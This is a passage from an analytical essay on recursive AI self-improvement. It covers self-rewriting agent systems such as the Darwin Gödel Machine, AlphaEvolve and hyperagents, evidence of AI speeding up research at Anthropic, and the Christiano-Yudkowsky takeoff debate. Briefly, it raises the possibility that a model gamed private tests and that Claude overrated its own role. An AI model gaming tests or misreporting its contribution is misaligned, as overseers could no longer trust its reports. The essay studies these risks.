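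Chips may also stop being a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories. All their figures are rough judgements, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

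| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would keep accelerating | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50 per cent | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65 per cent | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80 per cent | About a hundred-thousandfold on Earth |

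The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots and chips, is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything that goes into making both, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design would tend to make growth accelerate. But growth would start at the pace of construction work. New chip designs are quicker to introduce because printing can begin within weeks, though at recent rates of growth it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

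These loops weaken the claim that compute is fixed, but only over periods long enough to replace the chips. They do little to make a leap within days more likely, and Davidson and colleagues now consider such a leap very unlikely because training takes time and compute is limited.

They find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, improvements in software and chip design are together too weak to make progress accelerate, and the explosion builds up over years as factories multiply. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold, fast enough to shorten the delays in the other feedback loops before it reaches its limits. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and fast progress resumes only after new chips and factories arrive. The first sharp rise in the bumpy scenario therefore comes before the long wait, whereas Yudkowsky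 expected it to come after.

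## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

Researchers can now test parts of the 1998 argument on programs that edit their own code. Most of these programs use a language model to do the editing, so they write code much better than EURISKO did. Useful points of comparison are which part each program rewrites, what stays fixed, how it selects which changes to keep, and whether its results improve steadily, stall or jump.

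### The Gödel machine

The most ambitious design is still theoretical. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the change is useful.

The machine starts with two routines. One interacts with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, and can be an ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The programmers also supply axioms, statements the machine may take as true. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, whatever the programmers know about its surroundings, and a formula for success, such as expected future reward minus computing costs.

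The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove that installing each one now will bring more reward than leaving the code alone. If it finds a proof, the machine installs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

The machine compares installing a rewrite now with leaving its code alone and continuing to search, so the comparison covers every rewrite it might find later. If installing a mediocre rewrite now would prevent a much better one later, there is no valid proof that the machine should install the mediocre one. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine never gets trapped by a change that looks good only in the short run, provided its axioms are consistent.

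But the machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine can never make some good rewrites. In practice, time is the bigger problem. Schmidhuber's searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks with every extra instruction. If there are ten possible instructions, and the shortest program that writes a useful proof has 30 of them, that program gets one part in 10³⁰ of the time. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly a million years to give it 30 steps.

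The axioms are also a problem, because nobody knows how to derive from them whether some changes will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

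Speed-ups are easier to prove useful. If the machine can double the speed of a subroutine that it will use for years, the change clearly saves more time than it takes to install. Schmidhuber thought that limited rewrites would often be easier to justify than total ones. A real Gödel machine might therefore begin by speeding up what it already does, like Yudkowsky's optimising compiler, and need much harder proofs before it could redesign its architecture. Its code would stay the same during each search for a proof and change all at once when the search succeeded, but the optimality theorem gives no reason to expect these changes to become larger or more frequent.

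### The Self-Taught Optimizer

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build such a self-rewriting solver until powerful language-model agents became available. These systems test their changes instead of proving them useful.

An early example is the system that Eric Zelikman and three colleagues presented in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). It begins with a short program, the seed improver, that uses a language model to try to improve other programs. In each round, the current improver works on its own code. The system scores a new improver by how much it improves solutions to ordinary tasks. The language model and the measure of success stay fixed.

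Zelikman and his colleagues expected an improver that was good at ordinary tasks to be good at improving itself too. They found that the improver made fewer useful changes when they described the measure of success in English instead of giving it the measure's source code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system improves coding agents by testing them on programming tasks. They similarly expected that an agent that got better at these tasks would also get better at modifying itself, because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task.

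Each agent consists of Python code wrapped around a language model with fixed weights, so the system rewrites only its scaffold. The first agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only replace a whole file at a time. From there, the system repeated five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
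3. The parent adds this improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from public software projects, the strongest agents face another 140.
5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score a and the number n of its working offspring:

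weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no working offspring gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This rule keeps the search from concentrating on a few early successes. The agents can't change the rule, the archive, the instructions for o1 or the tests.

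After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. It could now view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. It also made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose the best. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score on the full test from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts switched off. The Polyglot figures here come from a smaller set of 50 tasks.

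| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23% | 14% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points even when the first agent wrote every change, so the improver never benefited from its own improvements. Allowing the improver to change added another 11 points, a little over a third of the total gain. This supports the whole-system claim, because agents that got better at the task also got better at making the next agent, though most of the gain didn't depend on this.

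The archive mattered more: without it, the system gained only 3 points, even though each agent was still modifying itself. About 51 per cent of the full system's new agents could still edit code. The figure was 32.5 per cent when the first agent wrote every change, and the same when the system kept no archive. Self-modification seems to have produced agents that were better at making improvements only when people had supplied a way to go back and build on earlier agents.

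The extra 11 points on SWE-bench came with more than twice the spending. A full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each comparison run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. Testing the changes was probably more expensive than making them. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost around $350, so testing the 41 or so agents that could still edit code would account for about $14,000 of the full run's cost.

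Another worry is that o1 saw the private tests for the tasks the agents had failed, so it could have suggested tricks for passing them. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and found no sign of this. The best agent from SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never seen. The first agent scored about half that.

### Whether its curve shows breakthroughs

Progress on SWE-bench was uneven. Two ancestors of the best agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but later agents in the line set new records. A burst of later improvements built on agent 24's code. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence for keeping weak but unusual agents.

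It also looks a little like Yudkowsky's stall and breakthrough, but even a fixed improver making random changes would produce a staircase, because the best score so far in any search stays flat until a new agent beats it. Chance also affects the height of the steps. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will typically be off by 3 or 4 percentage points on a test of 200 tasks, and by about 6 on a test of 60.

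A breakthrough in the 1998 sense requires agent 24 to have been a better improver. It may instead have been a better starting point, in the way that a well-organised program is easier for anyone to extend. Having the first agent modify agent 24's code would test this. If the same burst of improvements follows, agent 24's skill as an improver contributed little to the original burst.

The model inside the agent also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's score rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent. The same replacement did not raise the first agent's score of 19 per cent, so the newer model helped only when the agent's scaffold was good enough to make use of it.

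The improved scaffold for the Polyglot benchmark was developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, and it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32 to 33.3 per cent. Some of the system's changes may have compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses. If so, those gains would disappear whenever a developer installed a better model, and they couldn't accumulate across generations of models.

### AlphaEvolve and the savings at Google

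Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve mostly rewrites programs other than itself, but some of those programs help train the models it runs on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A person supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Two Gemini models propose edits, with the faster one supplying many ideas and the stronger one occasionally supplying better ones. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new program and stores promising versions in a database. Later prompts include several of these versions, so the models can build on them.

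AlphaEvolve also evolves some of the instructions in its prompts, so a small part of the improver changes too. Progress was slower without this prompt evolution, according to Graphcore Research's summary of the experiments, *AlphaEvolve*. The Gemini weights and the scoring function stay fixed during a run.

Getting the scoring function right can be a large share of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Der Spiegel's expert described the same division of labour, in which people decide what to improve and AI works out how.

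Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. In one case, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. It reached this result through a series of 15 changes to the starting program.

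For many of the problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a sequence of search programs, each of which started from the best solution so far. The early ones made large gains from a crude or random start, and the later ones made fine adjustments, as Hanson would expect. Some of the later gains were tiny. For a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the best known value fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. But the previous best may already have been close to the true optimum, which would have left almost no room for any system to improve on it.

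The savings at Google say more about recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives these figures:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- A routine for multiplying large matrices became 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.
- A widely used routine for computing attention became up to 32.5 per cent faster.
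- Optimising such routines takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

The second figure illustrates Amdahl's law. A 23 per cent speed-up that saves only 1 per cent overall implies that the routine took up about 5 per cent of the training time. On a 90-day training run, the saving is less than a day. If language models become three times as efficient each year, the estimate Ho and Whitfill used, a 1 per cent gain equals about three days of normal progress.

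The loop exists, but this part is weak. For the feedback gain k to reach 1, finishing Gemini's training a day earlier would have to help AlphaEvolve find another saving of the same size. The time saved for engineers could matter more, because they can spend it on other research. In a second announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing its AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for managing fast temporary storage, a job that had taken people months.

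Because these are successes the company chose to announce rather than a series of comparable measurements, they don't show whether AlphaEvolve's savings are growing or shrinking.

AlphaEvolve improves when its language models do. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a language model and didn't benefit from a larger one, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and benefits from a larger model. A better Gemini therefore makes AlphaEvolve better, and AlphaEvolve can help train the next Gemini, but each turn of that loop includes a training run.

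### Hyperagents and other successors

An obvious limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that people wrote the instructions that told o1 how to look for improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports the criticism that such systems are rigid where they most need flexibility, because their designers fix the improvement procedure and allow changes only to what it is applied to.

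In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including its own code. The first meta agent got little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive and the tests worked much as before, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

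On the full Polyglot test, the system's score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, which is comparable to its predecessor. Its advantage was outside programming. In one task, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers, and hyperagents reached 71 per cent accuracy on papers they hadn't seen. When the first meta agent made every change, the median over five runs stayed at zero.

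The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Guessing "accept" or "reject" in that format would have been right about half the time. Part of the early improvement therefore came from learning to format answers correctly. The starting program was also very simple, which left a lot of easy gains.

The meta agents developed useful habits of their own, writing code to track scores across generations and keeping notes on which changes had worked. One change made the agent far too lenient, and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent, from 61 per cent in an earlier version. The meta agent recorded the over-correction in its notes, and the next change added explicit grounds for rejection.

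Zhang and colleagues measured the improver separately from the task. They took hyperagents that had practised on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and gave them the new task of grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and couldn't change itself during the test.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
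|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This result is better evidence that the improver changed than a rising task score would be, because the task agents had learned little that helped with grading, and almost all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement should look like this on a small scale, although the graders again started with scores of zero because of the answer format.

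In the next experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the practised hyperagents work on grading for 200 rounds and keep changing their own meta agents. The practised hyperagents reached 64 per cent, while those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent in the same number of rounds. The difference was not statistically significant. Practice had made the hyperagents improve faster, but there was little sign that it raised their final score.

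The first of these results also limits what we can conclude from the second. A practised improver that couldn't change itself had already reached 63 per cent in 50 rounds. Another 150 rounds, with permission to change everything in the program, added only about one percentage point.

Other successors change different parts of the procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This makes sense if an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The same survey describes Live-SWE-agent, which builds and changes its tools while working on a task. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent edits itself without seeing any task scores, using records of its earlier changes and the checks it ran on them. That avoids most of the testing that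 made the Darwin Gödel Machine expensive, but also removes the direct evidence that a change has helped.

None of these agents change their own weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that would rewrite their own training code, but left this for later because training a model takes so much computing. Programs that learn by playing against themselves do change their weights. Some have become better than any human at chess and Go, and as a program improves, so does the opponent it learns from. But as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out, people designed the learning algorithm, and it stays fixed throughout.

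### Why a score out of 100 can mislead

An agent that gains 30 points in its first month and 4 in its fourth has not necessarily reached diminishing returns. These scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so the gains have to shrink eventually, however fast the agent is improving.

If each month of self-improvement multiplied an agent's odds of solving a task by four, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 per cent (odds of 1:4 to 1:1) would be the size of one month's gain.

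| Odds of success | Score | Gain since the last month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 1.5% | |
| 1 to 16 | 6% | 4 points |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 14 points |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 points |
| 16 to 1 | 94% | 14 points |
| 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 4 points |

Measured in odds, the agent improved by the same factor every month, but someone might report a breakthrough after seeing only the first four rows, or conclude that the agent was stalling after seeing only the last three. Odds may not be the right scale either, but the example shows that the shape of such a curve may come from the test.

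The mix of tasks can also create jumps. If a third of the tasks require edits to very long files, an agent that learns to edit single lines may suddenly solve many of them, even though the change took it only a few minutes. An agent may also stop well short of 100 per cent because some tasks have wrong answers or are impossible with the tools available.

Comparisons on the same test are more informative. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent wrote every change improved early, but its gains then tapered off and it finished at 39 per cent. A ceiling set by the test or the model can't explain the slowdown, because the full system reached 50 per cent with the same test and model.

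The best measurement would test the improver itself. Researchers could save the improver after rounds 20, 40, 60 and 80, give each version the same weak program and the same budget, and compare how much each improves the program. If the later versions kept increasing their lead over the earlier ones, returns would be holding up even if the task score had stopped rising. The grading experiment made this comparison for two versions, the first improver and a practised one. Finding out whether the gains were growing or shrinking would take several more versions and a test on which none of them came close to the maximum score.

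### How much was open to change

The systems differ most in how much of the improver they can reach.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed | When it keeps a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software | The initial hardware | When it has a proof of higher expected reward |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | Model, measure of success | When the new improver does better on ordinary tasks |
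| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Model, archive, parent selection, instructions for finding improvements, tests | When the new agent can still edit code |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks of a target program, some prompt text | Model, search procedure, scoring function | When the program scores well or adds variety |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Model, parent selection, tests | When the new program runs |

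The Darwin Gödel Machine's 11-point advantage suggests that getting better at the task also made it better at making further improvements. The grading experiment shows the same for hyperagents more directly. For AlphaEvolve, the effect comes through Gemini's training and is small so far. None of these results amounts to self-sustaining acceleration, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that theirs doesn't establish it.

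Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for only 80, and its designers left open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run. A plateau by itself is compatible with both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. Yudkowsky would expect one from any system that can't change the parts holding it back, which here could include the model, the tests or the search procedure. Hanson would expect one because the easy changes come first.

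One way to tell them apart is to let the system change another part of itself and see whether progress resumes. In a further experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as random choice. In every run, the hyperagents reinvented a standard method for balancing promising options against untried ones. Their average score on paper review and robot rewards was 49 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for random choice and 53 per cent for the human-written rule. With five runs of each, these differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a sudden advance.

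## Whether AI-assisted research is producing steady or sudden progress

The programs in those experiments couldn't change the language model they relied on for most of their reasoning. AI companies can change theirs, and their models now write most of the code that goes into the next models. If self-improvement comes in stalls and sharp jumps, these companies should be the first to see them.

### The loop inside an AI company

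*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes how coding at Anthropic has changed. People wrote all the code until about 2023, when they began pasting in short pieces from chatbots. By 2025 agents could edit whole files. Now an engineer can hand an agent several hours of work, and the agent may pass parts of it to other agents.

People still choose the goals. Copies of the current model write code, run experiments and report the results, and staff decide what goes into the next training run. That run produces new weights, and copies of the new model take over the work.

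A seed AI would edit itself and continue as the improved program, whereas Claude, Anthropic's model, helps build a different model and doesn't become more capable by doing so. People also keep the process going. If the copies of Claude run out of useful ideas, an engineer can supply one, as Lenat did for EURISKO. Steady progress at an AI company is therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about sharp breakthroughs, since in 1998 he expected slow improvement wherever people were helping.

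Favaro and Clark report that human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing a large amount of code, and that staff have more ideas than they can pursue. Anthropic now has Claude check each proposed code change as well. In a test on past changes, this automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's chatbot site.

### Lines of code and research progress

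In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

If AI takes twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, eight times the lines amounts to four times the useful code. Suppose research also depends on other work that AI hasn't sped up, and output rises with the square root of each. Four times the code then doubles what a researcher produces. Progress also depends on compute. If compute stays fixed and progress rises with the square root of researchers' output, the company advances only 1.4 times as fast. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show that an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a modest speed-up in research.

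Staff surveys don't settle the matter. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Controlled trials have become harder to run. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. A follow-up suggested that newer tools sped up work, but METR couldn't say by how much. Some programmers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit.

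Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster.

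In another experiment, agents running on Claude studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

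### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of the overall speed-up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined unpublished data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

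METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

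METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. If these figures are right, a year at Anthropic now brings about 23 months of progress at the old pace, and AI accounts for roughly nine of the eleven extra months.

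A doubled pace is a substantial feedback effect, but it doesn't show that the loop can keep accelerating by itself. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Whether the speed-up looks sudden depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. He argues that this reading no longer works once the graph includes the company's unreleased models, and that progress then looks faster throughout. The speed-up may therefore look more sudden to outsiders than to the company's own staff.

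### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement doesn't rely on company data. It gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and times the people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. (A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for the job.)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Earlier estimates for comparison appear in ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) and in *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post that used METR's first revision of its tasks.

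| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt | Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2025 only | 3 months | 16-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Trend in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

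Progress clearly sped up in 2024 or 2025, but it's much less clear that it has kept speeding up. The latest doubling time is no shorter than the one for 2025 alone, although the tasks changed in between. Runaway growth would require each doubling to take less time than the last, which these figures don't show.

The growth rate appears to have risen suddenly rather than gradually, but ability itself did not jump. ryan_greenblatt remarked that progress in 2025 had involved no very large jumps, despite much bigger training runs. This pattern matches Hanson's 1998 argument that sudden changes come in rates, not levels.

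The most likely cause was also a human decision, as developers began putting far more compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before the change. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. AI's own help with research may have prevented the slowdown, but the trend alone isn't enough to establish that.

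The horizons are much less reliable than the doubling times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 70 hours by November, not 27. But METR had replaced many of its tasks by then, so the 12-hour and 27-hour figures aren't directly comparable.

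In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, although a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

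### Where models still fall short

METR's trend covers tasks with checkable answers, but for its November update METR also tried some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

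Favaro and Clark describe a similar gap at Anthropic. Claude can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment someone else has specified, but it still falls well short when it has to choose the goal itself. They think people remain better at picking problems, deciding which results to believe and noticing when an approach has failed.

Deciding which results to believe matters a great deal for self-improvement, because a loop that runs without people will keep some bad changes if it can't distinguish them from good ones.

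Models' research judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

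A lack of judgement is a plausible bottleneck in AI-assisted research, though it isn't quite the architecture bottleneck that Yudkowsky expected. So far, people have supplied the missing judgement.

### Sudden results from steady gains

A gradual increase can have sudden effects when something depends on crossing a threshold. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. A 2 per cent increase would have taken that figure past 2, the threshold for doubling.

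Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure that sorts research work into levels of AI involvement. By this measure, AI was leading 26 per cent of the work by August 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had taken over each kind. AI was at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. If many tasks were just short of the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all over it within months. Claude may also have rated its own role too generously.

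The most dramatic example of 2026 came from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

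Steady progress can produce a burst like this. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that gets each step wrong 20 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of such proofs. Halving the error rate raises that to 12 per cent, and halving it again raises it to 36 per cent. If the error rate halves every six months, the rise from 1 to 36 per cent takes a year, even though the error rate falls at a constant pace throughout.

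Famous open problems are also similar in difficulty, because mathematicians have already solved the easier ones. A modest improvement in an AI's ability can therefore take it from solving almost none of them to solving many at once.

The timing of publication can make progress look even more sudden. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems and released its results on 372 of them on a single day in October. Of those results, 63 per cent were full solutions, and the average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. A company can run such a model on thousands of problems in parallel, so the results arrive together even if the model's ability hasn't changed during the work.

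None of this is evidence of self-improvement, because proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't make a model better at proving the next one. The same models would have solved these problems just as fast if people had built them without help from AI. AI probably did help to build them, as METR's assessment suggests, but the number of solved problems doesn't measure how much it helped.

The burst shows how little warning a steady trend may give, since someone who counted only solved problems would have seen almost no progress for years.

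### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of models from human feedback, has argued since 2018 that progress will be continuous. In his essay *Takeoff speeds*, he reasoned that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Because many people want useful AI, he expected them to build and sell the mediocre version as soon as it was worth anything. He concluded that the world would already have been changing quickly for some time when the great one arrived.

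Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in a 2021 exchange, *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*. Yudkowsky's main example was again human evolution, in which a fairly small change from an ape's brain led to an enormous change in what the animal could do. He also thought that people can't predict when a qualitatively new ability will appear from a smooth curve on a measured score.

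Christiano responds to the evolutionary example by arguing that chimpanzees were never under much pressure to be good at technology, so easy gains were left when our ancestors came under that pressure. AI developers aim for useful abilities all the time and take the easy gains as they appear. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps in AI than in evolution, but it assumes that developers can see where the gains are, and for a long time they failed to see the gains from larger neural networks.

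Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period that would end before the first one-year doubling began. Yudkowsky doubted that the slower doubling would come first. Neither doubling has happened yet, so the forecast is unresolved.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one nearer-term question on which they disagreed, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano put it at 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in mid-2025. On this evidence alone, someone who had given the two men equal credence should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but he was right that it would be continuous, because a slightly worse Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard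 the year before.

The next table compares the two views with what has happened so far.

| What has happened | Christiano's view | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools slowed some programmers in early 2025, and by August 2026 AI led a quarter of Anthropic's research work | Predicts it | Allows it |
| Time horizons kept doubling without a large jump | Predicts it | Allows it before the critical level |
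| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gave it 8 per cent | Gave it at least 16 per cent |
| A third of the best-known mathematics problems fell in six months | Fits, since weaker mathematical systems came first | Fits, as a new ability with sudden effects |
| No AI has yet built its successor without people | Fits | Fits |

The first two rows favour Christiano, because a view deserves more credit for predicting an outcome than for merely allowing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that becoming smart enough to improve itself isn't a crucial threshold for an AI, and that AI systems would do research much as people do and gradually get better at it. Events up to late 2026 match that description closely. AI has been a mediocre AI researcher for more than a year, and companies have used it at every stage.

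Steady progress so far doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he predicts a sudden break at a level of ability that no system has reached. But this also makes his view hard to test in advance, since steady progress is compatible with it until a system reaches that level.

### Jack Clark's forecast

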